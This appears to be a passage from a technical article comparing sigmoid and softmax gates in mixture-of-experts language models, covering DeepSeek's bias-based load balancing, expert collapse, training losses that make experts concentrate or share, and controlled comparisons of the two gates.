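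At the end of each training step, the training program counts the tokens that each expert received in the whole batch. It then lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed amount $\gamma$ and raises the bias of every underloaded expert by the same amount.

DeepSeek set $\gamma$ to 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and to zero for the last 500 billion, so the biases stopped changing before pre-training ended. The biases still affect the weights indirectly, because they help determine which scores the gate normalises over.

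DeepSeek-V3 also limits each token to experts on at most four machines, to reduce communication. It ranks the machines by the sum of the two highest scores among their experts, so an expert with a high score may not be selected if its machine ranks too low. The weak penalty, with an $\alpha$ of 0.0001, guards against extreme imbalance within a single sequence. Li points out that it is therefore inaccurate to describe DeepSeek-V3 as having no balancing loss.

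Since the gate adds the bias after the activation, the activation can now affect which experts run. In the table below, the logits in each pair are two points apart, and the lower-ranked expert gets a bias of 0.01:

| Logits | Sigmoid scores | Gap | Scores with the bias | Does the order reverse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 and 5 | 0.9991 and 0.9933 | 0.006 | 0.9991 and 1.0033 | Yes |
| 1 and −1 | 0.7311 and 0.2689 | 0.462 | 0.7311 and 0.2789 | No |

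If the higher-ranked expert were overloaded and the other underloaded at every step, the gap would shrink by 0.002 per step. With the logits unchanged, the first pair would swap places after three steps and the second after 232. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves that, when scores are fixed, one update can swap the order of two experts for a token only if their biased scores differ by less than twice the update speed.

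When many experts have high logits, small biases can decide which of them run, so selection is weak evidence that the gate scored one expert above another. Adding the bias to the logits instead would treat both pairs alike, since reversing either would take a bias of more than 2. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* describes the method as adding the bias to the logits, but Wang and colleagues and DeepSeek both add it to the scores.

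With softmax, whether a given bias reverses the order of two experts can depend on an unrelated third expert. If a layer had only two experts, with logits 7 and 5, their softmax scores would differ by 0.76. Adding a third expert with a logit of 10 would cut that difference to 0.04. Wang and colleagues found biases harder to adjust with softmax for this reason. In their softmax models, they changed each bias in proportion to the expert's excess or shortage of tokens, instead of by a fixed amount.

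With sigmoid gates, the bias method balanced the load much better than the penalty did. In a one-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert's load was on average 72% above an even share under the penalty and 4% above it under the bias method. The bias method also lowered perplexity slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. In a three-billion-parameter model, it reduced the excess load from 52% to 4% and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92. An update speed of 0.0001 was too slow early in training, and 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later.

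DeepSeek repeated the comparison with models of 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters, using sigmoid gates throughout. The bias method did better on most benchmarks. With it, the larger model's score rose from 40.2 to 46.3 on HumanEval, a programming test, but fell from 68.3 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

A smaller experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* helps to explain the gain. The researchers compared the bias method with two penalties, one that enforced balance within each sequence and one that enforced it only over a whole batch:

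| Model size | Loss, penalty per sequence | Loss, penalty per batch | Loss, bias method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 2.258 | 2.253 | 2.253 |
| 3 billion | 2.085 | 2.080 | 2.080 |

The penalty computed over each batch did as well as the bias method, so most of the bias method's advantage probably comes from balancing over a batch, and little from removing the penalty's gradient. Balancing over a batch lets an expert take far more than its share of the tokens in a mathematical text, for example, as long as it takes fewer elsewhere. DeepSeek found that experts did specialise more by subject in a model trained with the bias method than in one trained with a penalty.

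### Why DeepSeek moved to sigmoid

The earlier DeepSeekMoE design used softmax. Wang and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepSeek, switched to sigmoid for their main experiments because it gave better results. Their one-billion-parameter models had these perplexities:

| Balancing method | Sigmoid | Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | 9.56 | 9.604 |
| Bias | 9.50 | 9.599 |

Sigmoid's advantage is about 0.5% with the penalty and 1% with the bias, but the settings differed in both comparisons. The softmax model with the penalty used a strength of 0.0003, which gave it the lowest perplexity, while the sigmoid model used 0.001. The two bias models used different update rules. In a separate comparison over a range of penalty strengths, softmax had higher perplexity than sigmoid at similar levels of balance, and its performance dropped more when the load was uneven.

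This small result comes from a single model size and does not cover the gate that DeepSeek-V3 later used. Wang and colleagues' formula for the layer does not rescale the weights of the six selected experts, so the comparison was between plain sigmoid and softmax over all 64 experts. DeepSeek-V3 followed four months later with a normalised sigmoid, which its report describes as "slightly different" from DeepSeek-V2 without giving a reason there. Nguyen and colleagues presented the statistical case for the normalised sigmoid in 2025.

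### The gates in current models

Developers have not converged on one activation:

| Model | Experts chosen per token | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 6 of 160 | Softmax |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 8 of 256 | Normalised sigmoid |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 8 of 128 | Softmax, rescaled over the chosen experts |
| GLM-4.5-Air (2025) | 8 of 128 | Normalised sigmoid |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 4 of 128 | Softmax over the chosen experts |
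| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 6 of 384 | Normalised square root of softplus |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 16 of 896 | Normalised sigmoid |

The details for Qwen3 and GLM come from Bandarkar and colleagues, and the expert counts for DeepSeek-V2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss come from Li. The Qwen3 and gpt-oss gates perform their steps in different orders but compute the same function of the chosen logits, because of the cancellation shown earlier.

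Developers have published little to justify these choices. Bandarkar and colleagues report that GLM's developers attribute better performance to sigmoid's more even weights. Song and colleagues suggest that the normalised sigmoid in DeepSeek-V3 helps prevent extremely skewed scores, but this interpretation comes from outside DeepSeek. The 2024 comparison is still the closest thing to a numerical justification for the DeepSeek models.

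The same is true of the newest change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that model, announces the switch from sigmoid to $\sqrt{\log(1+e^z)}$ in one sentence, without a reason or a comparison. The formula itself suggests a possible benefit. A sigmoid levels off at 1, while the new function keeps growing, roughly as the square root of the logit. The scores for logits 7 and 5 are now 0.41 apart, and those for 1 and −1 are 0.59 apart, so a bias of 0.01 reverses neither pair. The normalised weights also depend less on the overall level of the logits:

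| Logits | Normalised sigmoid | Normalised square root of softplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 5, 4, 3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.31, 0.26, 0.23, 0.20 |
| 3, 1, 0, −1 | 0.39, 0.30, 0.20, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.27, 0.19, 0.13 |
| −1, −3, −4, −5 | 0.79, 0.14, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.56, 0.22, 0.14, 0.08 |

An analyst could therefore learn more from DeepSeek-V4's weights than from normalised sigmoid weights when all the logits are high, because the sigmoid then makes the experts look almost equal. The analyst would first need to divide DeepSeek-V4's weights by 1.5. The default configuration in Hugging Face's software library rescales them to sum to 1 and then multiplies them by 1.5, so a weight of 0.3 is a fifth of the total.

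DeepSeek-V4 uses hash routing in its first three mixture-of-experts layers, where a fixed function of the token's identity determines the experts. The token "bank" goes to the same six experts whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. The learned gate still sets the weights of those six, according to Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The gate computes the weights from the token's context-dependent vector, so in these layers only the weights, not the choice of experts, can reveal anything about context.

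DeepSeek sometimes separated expert selection from the rest of the computation during training, too. The training loss occasionally jumped, which the researchers traced to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers that routing seemed to make worse. After a jump, they returned to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily chose experts with an older copy of the model's parameters, while using the current parameters for everything else. This prevented further jumps but made training about 20% slower while it was active. The *DeepSeek-V4* report leaves open why it works.

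### When the bias leaks into the weights

DeepSeek's method keeps the bias out of the gate weights, but some software based on it does not. Kempner Institute's *Routers*, the documentation for the KempnerForge training library, includes a gate labelled "DeepSeek-V3 style". The gate's code adds the bias to the logit, applies the sigmoid to the sum, selects the top k experts and rescales their biased scores to get the weights.

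Suppose this gate selects two experts that both have a logit of zero, with biases of 0.5 and −0.5. Their sigmoid values, which are also their weights, are 0.62 and 0.38. DeepSeek-V3's gate would give each expert a weight of 0.5. The first expert gets more weight here only because it received too few other tokens during training.

The leaked weights are still the numbers that multiply the experts' outputs, but they are a less reliable sign of how well each expert suits the token. Two experts' weights can differ because of the token, the experts' past popularity, or both. Because the biases are stored, an analyst can separate these effects by applying the sigmoid to the logits alone and comparing the results with the weights the layer used. The analyst has to read the code to know whether this is necessary, because the label "DeepSeek-V3 style" covers both versions.

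## Training a gate to concentrate or to share

The activation function converts logits into weights, but training determines the logits. One softmax gate can learn to give a single expert nearly all the weight, while another with the same design weights all experts almost equally. The training loss is one of the main reasons for this difference.

### Losses that make experts cooperate or compete

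Jacobs and colleagues compared two ways of measuring error in 1991. Let $d$ be the correct output for an input, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$, and $y=\sum_i g_io_i$ the blended output. The first loss is the squared error of the blend. The second is the average of the experts' own squared errors, weighted by the gate:

$$L_{\text{blend}}=\|d-y\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{avg}}=\sum_i g_i\|d-o_i\|^2$$

Differentiating each loss with respect to one expert's output gives

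$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{blend}}}{\partial o_i}=-2g_i(d-y),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{avg}}}{\partial o_i}=-2g_i(d-o_i).$$

Under the blended loss, every expert receives the same correction, $d-y$, scaled by its weight. Each expert therefore learns to cancel the error the others leave, and a change in one expert changes the correction for all of them. Under the averaged loss, training compares each expert's output with the target separately.

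The gate's gradients differ too. Combining each loss with the softmax derivative gives, for expert $i$'s logit,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{blend}}}{\partial z_i}=-2g_i(d-y)\cdot(o_i-y),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{avg}}}{\partial z_i}=g_i\big(\|d-o_i\|^2-L_{\text{avg}}\big).$$

The averaged loss raises the weight of any expert whose error is below the weighted average, while the blended loss raises the weight of any expert whose output would pull the blend towards the target, even if that output is itself far from the target.

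Suppose the target is 10, expert A returns 8 with a weight of 0.8, and expert B returns 16 with a weight of 0.2. The blend is 9.6, slightly too low:

| | Expert A (output 8) | Expert B (output 16) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blended loss, change in output | Up | Up, away from the target |
| Blended loss, change in weight | Down | Up |
| Averaged loss, change in output | Up | Down |
| Averaged loss, change in weight | Up | Down |

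Hinton uses a similar case in *Lecture 15* to explain why averaging predictions can be a bad way to train the predictors. The blended loss moves B further from the right answer because raising B brings the blend closer to it.

In the example the blended loss is only 0.16, while the averaged loss is 10.4. The difference is the experts' disagreement with the blend, as an identity set out in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* shows:

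$$L_{\text{blend}}=L_{\text{avg}}-\sum_i g_i\|o_i-y\|^2$$

The last term is 10.24 here. Training on the blended loss therefore rewards experts for disagreeing as well as for being accurate. The averaged loss removes the reward for disagreement, which is not always an improvement. In small image and tabular experiments in the same paper, rewarding the gates for disagreement among the experts gave better average performance on three of four tasks.

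The two losses are also lowest at different weights. With the experts unchanged, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 make the blend exactly 10, so the blended loss is lowest when the experts share the weight. The averaged loss is linear in the weights, so for any single input it is lowest when the most accurate expert has all the weight.

In practice Jacobs and colleagues used a third loss, which worked better than the averaged one:

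$$L_{\text{mix}}=-\log\sum_i g_i\,e^{-\frac12\|d-o_i\|^2}$$

Its gradient with respect to an expert's output is $-h_i(d-o_i)$, where

$$h_i=\frac{g_i\,e^{-\frac12\|d-o_i\|^2}}{\sum_j g_j\,e^{-\frac12\|d-o_j\|^2}}.$$

The number $h_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the responsibility once the correct answer is known. Suppose two experts have equal weights and errors of 2 and 3. The averaged loss corrects the worse expert 1.5 times as fast as the better one. The third loss corrects the better expert about eight times as fast as the worse one, so a small early lead turns into specialisation.

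The gradient with respect to a gate logit is $g_i-h_i$. Jacobs and Jordan point out in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* that training therefore moves each weight $g_i$ towards the expert's share of responsibility, $h_i$. They add that usually only one expert has a large share for a given input, so only that expert learns from it.

In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton trained a mixture of experts on a ten-vowel task. As expected, the trained gate nearly always gave one expert a weight close to 1. When the gate also received the speaker's identity, a typical mixture of ten experts used six. One expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children, although nobody had told the model which speakers were men and which were children.

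Current language models train on the blended output. A mixture-of-experts layer passes on only the weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so each expert receives the error signal for that sum multiplied by its own gate weight. Any competition among the experts has to come from the gate's normalisation or from top-k selection.

### Does softmax make a few experts dominate?

Pham and colleagues report the criticism that competition in softmax lets a few experts dominate. In *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating*, Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo (2024) write more cautiously that softmax "may lead to unnecessary competition" and potentially to such a collapse.

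The fixed total of softmax weights cannot cause collapse by itself, because the gradient can move weight towards a neglected expert as easily as towards a popular one. Collapse also requires something that keeps rewarding the expert that is already most popular. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, adds such a reward to a softmax gate and works out when it causes collapse.

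The model has two experts with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. At each step, a softmax with temperature $T$ gives the probability of selecting each expert. The selected expert's score then rises by a small amount proportional to $a$, the reinforcement strength. Both scores also decay towards zero at a rate $\gamma$, and a constant drift can favour one expert. If the steps are small, the gap $\delta=r_1-r_2$ follows

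$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=a\tanh\frac{\delta}{2T}-\gamma\delta+h,$$

where $h$ is the difference between the two drifts. The tanh term is the difference between the two selection probabilities, which runs from −1 to 1.

When the gap is small, $\tanh(\delta/2T)$ is about $\delta/2T$. Reinforcement then widens the gap at a rate of $a/2T$ per unit of gap, and decay narrows it at a rate of $\gamma$ per unit. With no drift, the balanced state is stable if $a$ is at most $2\gamma T$. Above this threshold, any small lead grows until the model reaches one of two lopsided states. If $\gamma$ and $T$ are both 1 and $a$ is 3, the leading expert ends up with about 93% of the inputs.

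The lopsided state is hard to undo. If $a$ is 4, a drift towards the neglected expert has no lasting effect until it reaches about 1.07. The load then suddenly switches to that expert, and switching it back takes an equally large drift in the other direction. For $n$ experts, the threshold for losing balance rises to $n\gamma T$, but Kiselev analyses the lopsided states in full only for two experts.

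The same rule allows a rough test of the proposed remedy, which Kiselev does not try. Replacing softmax with a normalised sigmoid multiplies the widening rate near balance by $1-\sigma(r/T)$, where $r$ is the experts' common score. Without drift, reinforcement pushes $r$ above zero, and the widening rate then stays below $\gamma$ however large $a$ is, so balance remains stable against small disturbances. But if a negative drift holds the scores at −3 (with $T$ equal to 1), the factor is 0.95 and the threshold returns almost to the softmax value. In this model, therefore, whether a normalised sigmoid gate is safe depends on the level of its scores.

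Kiselev's experiments with trained gates are small. In one, two straight-line experts learned a function with different rules for negative and positive inputs, using a softmax gate and the blended loss. With little or no external bias towards either expert, the gate used both and switched between them near zero, where the rule changes. The gate collapsed to one expert, and the error rose, only when the bias was large. This is evidence against the strong form of the criticism, because the gate used softmax throughout.

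With top-1 selection, a bias towards one expert soon sent nearly every input to it. A load-balancing penalty made the change more gradual. When Kiselev fixed the bias at 2 and varied the penalty, weak penalties barely helped, but a strong enough one brought both experts back into use and reduced the error. In a test on small images of handwritten digits, averaged over five starting points, a larger bias without balancing also increased the imbalance and lowered accuracy. The experts in that test had only four hidden units each. Kiselev notes that a much wider expert could do the whole task alone, so collapse would hardly affect accuracy.

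These experiments show that collapse can happen and that balancing can counteract it. They are weaker evidence about what causes collapse in large models, because the reinforcement rule is an assumption and the trained gates had an external push towards one expert. Nobody has measured $a$ or $\gamma$ for a large language model's gate, so the threshold can't yet predict whether a particular training run will collapse.

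### Concentration for one input and balance over the data

Collapse shows up in a gate's global usage of its experts, and concentration in its local usage. With $n$ experts, three extreme cases are:

| Gate's behaviour | Average entropy per input | Entropy of the average weights | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always selects the same expert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always weights all experts equally | $\log n$ | $\log n$ | 0 |
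| Selects one expert per input and uses all equally often | 0 | $\log n$ | $\log n$ |

Su and Liu (2026), in *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE*, identify the difference in the last column as the mutual information between the input and the expert, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about which expert handles it. Although a collapsed gate and a uniform gate look like opposites, the mutual information is zero for both.

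Penalising only one of the entropies can therefore fail to have the intended effect. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (2022) reports that, in a model that processes both text and images, penalising high entropy for each text token concentrated the weights, but on the same expert for every text token. Adding a penalty on low entropy in the average weights restored a variety of experts. This second penalty switches off once that entropy reaches a set minimum, so the gate does not have to use all experts equally. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) still uses the same pair of penalties.

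Ordinary load balancing does not require concentration, since a gate that weights all experts equally for every input has perfectly balanced average weights. Experts can also share the load evenly while learning redundant transformations of the same tokens, as *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) points out. The paper adds a penalty for similar activity among experts running on the same token.

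### One architecture trained with different losses

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the loss more directly, changing only the loss and keeping the architecture and data fixed. (They are a different team from those behind ReMoE and the bias method.) They used reward models, which score possible responses to a prompt so that developers can train a language model towards responses people prefer.

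A frozen three-billion-parameter reward model supplied the features, and each expert was a single linear layer that turned them into a score. A small network with a softmax output set each expert's weight from the prompt alone. Routing was dense, although the paper calls its regularised version "sparse MoE" because most of the expert weights are close to zero.

Each training example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. If $\Delta_i$ is expert $i$'s score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, the basic loss is the average over examples of

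$$-\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x)\,\sigma(\Delta_i).$$

This has the same form as the third loss from 1991, with each expert's probability of choosing the right response in place of the exponential. So the ordinary model already had a competitive loss and a softmax gate. Wang and colleagues then added three penalties:

$$L_{\text{low}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{H(g(x))}{\log n}\right],\qquad L_{\text{bal}}=-\frac{H(\bar g)}{\log n},\qquad L_{\text{div}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2$$

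Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over inputs, and $\bar g$ is the average of the weights over a batch. The first penalty concentrates the weights for each input, and the second spreads the average weight across the experts. The third discourages any two experts from ranking responses in the same way. The usual strengths of the three penalties were 0.5, 0.5 and 2.

In the first experiment, models with five experts learned from 36,000 comparisons of Reddit answers. The posts fell into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), but training did not use these labels. Wang and colleagues labelled each expert afterwards, by the commonest category among the validation prompts that gave it the most weight. Purity is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weight test prompts that belong to its category. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy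 of all the experts on it, in percentage points. The results are averages over three runs:

| | Ordinary | Regularised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing entropy, as a share of the maximum | 0.996 | 0.157 |
| Correlation between experts | 0.594 | 0.010 |
| Categories with at least one expert | 67% | 100% |
| Expert purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Specialisation | −0.43 | 5.56 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 70.2% |

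The ordinary gate's entropy corresponds to 4.97 effective experts out of five, so a softmax gate can be almost uniform even with a loss that makes the experts compete. The regularised gate had about 1.3 effective experts.

The weights may be uniform because of the gate's gradient, $g_i-h_i$. If all the experts are equally likely to choose the right response, $h_i$ equals $g_i$ and the gradient is zero. Training therefore barely shifts the gate from equal weights while the experts behave alike, and equal weights do little to make the experts diverge. Wang and colleagues also applied random noise and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) to every gate to prevent collapse, which may have helped to keep the ordinary gate's weights uniform.

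The regularised gate's weights were easy to interpret on many prompts. The gate assigned 0.97 of the weight to one academic expert for a question about electron shells, and 0.78 to the other academic expert for a question about Eastern and Western philosophy. For a question about whether chopped garlic tastes better after a chemical reaction, it assigned 0.88 to the cooking expert and 0.12 to the academic expert that handled the electron question.

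This lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, leaving the model slightly behind a single-expert model (70.7%). Most of the loss came from the academic and professional categories, where the gate often failed to favour the best expert, which can happen even when a gate is concentrated. In one run, the expert with the most weight on academic prompts was right 65.8% of the time, while an expert labelled "fiction" was right 69.5% of the time.

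### What each penalty did

Wang and colleagues also trained models with different combinations of the penalties. Each row below comes from a single run:

| Penalties used | Entropy per input | Entropy of the average | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | 74.4% | −1.00 |
| Low entropy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.743 | 54.8% | −0.57 |
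| Balance | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.493 | 43.2% | −0.27 |
| Low correlation | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 70.0% | 0.47 |
| Low entropy and balance | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 43.2% | 0.06 |
| All three | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 85.6% | 5.77 |

The low-entropy penalty alone made the gate send every input to one expert, and the balance penalty alone made the gate uniform. With both penalties, the gate clearly favoured one expert for each input and used all the experts across inputs. The experts still made very similar judgements, though, so the gate's weights alone would have suggested a division of work that wasn't there. The correlation penalty was needed to make the experts different, but without the other two it also led to near-collapse.

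Purity can also mislead. The highest value in the full set of combinations, 92%, came from a nearly collapsed model. Purity depends on which prompts give an expert its highest weights, and those weights can all be tiny. It also varied a lot between runs. The ordinary model scored 74.4% in this run but averaged 60.8% over three.

### Steering and personalisation

Wang and colleagues tested whether the weights identified experts with real effects. They trained ten-expert models on a data set in which the preferred response depends on a stated attribute, such as clarity or creativity. For each attribute, they picked the expert whose highest-weight prompts most often involved that attribute. They then removed the attribute from the test prompts, set the chosen expert's weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and rescaled the other experts' weights.

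The measure of success was the share of wrong choices, made with the expert switched off, that became right when its weight was raised. In the regularised model this share rose with the expert's weight and passed 60% at full weight. On average it was 4.2 points above the best alternative, and few right choices became wrong. Raising the weight had much less effect in the ordinary model. Part of the effect came from having distinct experts, because raising the weight of randomly chosen experts in the regularised model also changed many choices. Choosing experts by their weights improved the result further.

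The team then trained models with 20 experts on a broader collection of preferences. Regularisation raised specialisation from 0.09 to 15.13 points and lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 83.8%. A language model wrote a description of each expert based on the prompts on which that expert received the most weight. These descriptions matched the weights on other prompts better in the regularised model (a correlation of 0.38, against 0.29), and five human raters found the regularised model's groups of prompts more coherent. But some experts overlapped, and the weights of two experts whose descriptions both concerned harmful requests had a correlation of 0.96.

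For personalisation, Wang and colleagues froze these experts and retrained only the gate on 50 examples of a new preference. Averaged over seven preferences, accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.1% in the regularised model and by 9.57 points to 53.5% in the ordinary one. This is the strongest practical argument for the penalties, because reweighting distinct experts can produce a much wider range of judgements than reweighting near-copies.

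The size of the advantage depended on the setting. With a different frozen model, the regularised model gained 36.09 points and the ordinary one gained 21.49. With a different set of training preferences, the gains were 21.78 and 16.38 points, but the regularised model started lower and the final accuracies were almost equal, at 79.2% and 78.7%. In a test with five simulated users, the regularised model gained 2.47 points and the ordinary one lost 0.74.

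### Nearly one-hot gates without an entropy penalty

Training can also concentrate a softmax gate without a penalty for doing so. In *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, published in October 2026, small mixtures of four experts learned to reproduce the outputs of a fixed Transformer. The final gates were nearly one-hot, with one weight close to 1 and the rest close to 0. Their average entropy was 0.166 or less, at most 12% of the possible 1.386, compared with 99.6% for the ordinary reward model.

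These gates were trained on the error of the blended output, a loss that encourages experts to share, according to the 1991 analysis. Yet they concentrated, while the ordinary reward model's gate stayed uniform under a competitive loss, so the type of loss alone does not determine the outcome. One possible explanation, which no experiment has yet tested, is that the regression experts had their own hidden layers and could become quite different from one another, whereas the reward experts were linear layers applied to the same frozen features.

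The gates also became more concentrated with more data. With top-p selection at a threshold of 0.7, the average number of experts selected fell from 1.21 with 8,000 training examples to 1.03 with 800,000 in one configuration, and from 1.37 to 1.07 in another. Each figure comes from a single run. The paper mentions two possible explanations but does not settle on a cause. Gates may naturally sharpen during training, or the trend may reflect how optimisation behaves over a fixed number of passes through the data. With the number of passes fixed, more examples also meant more training steps, so the effects of data and training time are hard to separate. The low entropy also does not show how the gates divided inputs among the experts, because it would be just as low if one expert handled nearly every input.

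## Deciding which gate learns better

Researchers have compared the two gates by training otherwise similar models and by proving how much data it takes to recover the experts under each gate. Sigmoid does better in the training runs, mostly by small margins. Its advantage is much larger in the theorems, but they are about recovering experts rather than predicting well, and they rely on assumptions that language models do not meet.

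### Sigmoid gates in small language models

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, argued for a sigmoid gate from the structure of an ordinary feed-forward block. The block has many hidden units, each with an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, and computes

$$y=\sum_i \max(0,\langle k_i,x\rangle)\,v_i.$$

Most units contribute nothing to a given token. In a dense model with 47 million parameters, fewer than 200 of the 2,053 units in each layer were active on average. A mixture-of-experts layer groups such units into experts and multiplies each expert's output by a gate weight. One unit's activation does not limit another's in a dense layer, so Csordás and colleagues saw no need for experts to compete either.

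Their layer has a plain sigmoid gate and runs four experts per token. The gate's expert vectors all start at the same length, so that no expert begins with an advantage. Training switches off whole experts at random, so that less-used experts are selected more often, and adds a penalty for uneven use over each batch. Even this model used softmax during training, because the penalty uses it to turn the logits into probabilities.

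The resulting models matched dense models with the same number of parameters. At 47 million parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.71, against 11.81 for the dense model, with a quarter of the computation in the feed-forward blocks. At 262 million it was 9.44 against 9.46, with an eighth of the computation. Csordás and colleagues then replaced the sigmoid with softmax and left the rest of the design alone:

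| Gate | 47 million parameters | 238 million, 128 experts | 262 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sigmoid | 11.59 | 10.37 | 9.44 |
| Softmax, rescaled over the chosen experts | 11.89 | 11.27 | 9.58 |
| Softmax, not rescaled | 12.05 | 10.54 | 9.62 |

Sigmoid beat the better softmax version by 2.5%, 1.6% and 1.5%. The first figure is the least certain, because the small sigmoid model has a perplexity of 11.59 in this comparison but 11.71 in the paper's main results, which would reduce the advantage to 1.5%. Other design choices mattered about as much as the gate. Removing all regularisation from the small sigmoid model raised its perplexity to 11.83, and using a standard initialisation raised it to 11.80.

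The large gap in the middle column coincides with expert collapse, as the rescaled softmax gate gave most of its weight to a few of the 128 experts. The softmax gate without rescaling used its experts about as evenly as the sigmoid gate did, but its perplexity was still 0.17 higher, so collapse cannot explain the whole difference.

This result also fits poorly with one reason for choosing sigmoid. Csordás and colleagues argued that softmax without rescaling encourages collapse, because the chosen experts then compete with the rejected ones as well as with each other. In their 128-expert models, however, only the rescaled version collapsed.

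### Running every expert

In *Finedeep*, Pan, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the gates under dense routing, where every expert runs on every token. They split each feed-forward block of a 1.6-billion-parameter language model into 16 small experts, arranged as two successive groups of eight, and trained the model on 100 billion tokens. The gate computes each expert's logit from that expert's output instead of from the layer's input, which is possible only because the expert has already run.

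| Model | Perplexity | Average score on nine benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary dense model | 12.42 | 39.88 |
| Finedeep with softmax | 12.27 | 40.84 |
| Finedeep with plain sigmoid | 12.23 | 41.41 |

Most of the improvement in perplexity came from the new architecture, since its softmax version already achieved 0.15 of the 0.19 points. Sigmoid did better on six benchmarks and softmax on three. The 0.57-point difference in the average is weak evidence, because other small changes also move the average. For example, with sigmoid gates in both cases, reducing each group from eight experts to four lowered the average by 0.41 points but raised perplexity by only 0.01.

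Pan and colleagues attribute sigmoid's advantage to the absence of competition. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because changing the gate also changed the total weight. If the logits start near zero, the eight sigmoid weights add up to about 4 and the softmax weights add up to 1, so the sigmoid layer's output starts about four times as large relative to the input the model adds back to it. The comparison by Csordás and colleagues has the same problem. Under the same assumption, the weights of their four chosen experts add up to 2 with sigmoid, 1 with rescaled softmax and 0.03 with unrescaled softmax over 128 experts.

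### The normalised sigmoid in controlled runs

Normalised sigmoid weights sum to 1, as softmax weights do, so comparing these two gates avoids the difference in total weight. In *On DeepSeekMoE*, Nguyen and colleagues trained language models with 66 experts, with and without shared experts. The models without shared experts chose eight experts per token. The others chose six and always ran two shared ones. The smaller models saw 6.5 billion tokens and the larger ones 26.2 billion. Within each row, only the gate changes:

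| Model | Perplexity, softmax | Perplexity, normalised sigmoid | Benchmarks, softmax | Benchmarks, normalised sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 158 million, no shared experts | 13.63 | 13.61 | 44.18% | 44.30% |
| 158 million, two shared experts | 13.49 | 13.42 | 44.66% | 44.42% |
| 679 million, no shared experts | 9.51 | 9.46 | 49.39% | 49.85% |
| 679 million, two shared experts | 9.52 | 9.49 | 49.45% | 49.95% |

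The normalised sigmoid had lower perplexity in every pair, by between 0.1% and 0.5%, and higher average accuracy in three of the four. This consistency is some evidence that it learns better, but the effect is smaller than in the experiments with a plain sigmoid. That would be expected if part of the plain sigmoid's advantage came from its larger total weight.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that the models with shared experts reached the ordinary softmax model's final benchmark performance in 70–80% of the training steps. This was true with either gate, so the shared experts probably account for most of the reduction.

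Their vision-language experiment used a model of about 4.4 billion parameters, but only the small network connecting the image encoder to the language model had experts. Four of the eight experts ran at a time. Without a shared expert, the average over nine benchmarks was 51.47% with softmax and 51.49% with the normalised sigmoid. Adding a shared expert changed the averages to 51.41% and 51.75%. Two benchmarks account for nearly all of that 0.34-point gap, and softmax did better on four of the nine.

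When DeepSeek changed the gate between DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3, it also changed the number of experts, the number run per token and the balancing method, among much else. Any of these could have produced V3's improvement over V2, so the improvement is not evidence about the gate. But Nguyen and colleagues also credit the gate with part of the improvement, and Pham and colleagues cite it in sigmoid's favour.

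These runs and the earlier comparison at one billion parameters make the normalised sigmoid a reasonable choice, though an advantage of half a percent or less could easily disappear with different tuning. The language models compared here have at most 1.6 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's total.

### Measuring how the gate settles

Nguyen and colleagues measured both the models' accuracy and the gates' behaviour during training. One measure was router saturation, the percentage of experts chosen for a token partway through training that the finished gate also chooses for it. After 5% of training, saturation had reached up to about 60%, whereas choosing eight of the 66 experts at random would give 12%. Saturation rose faster with the normalised sigmoid than with softmax.

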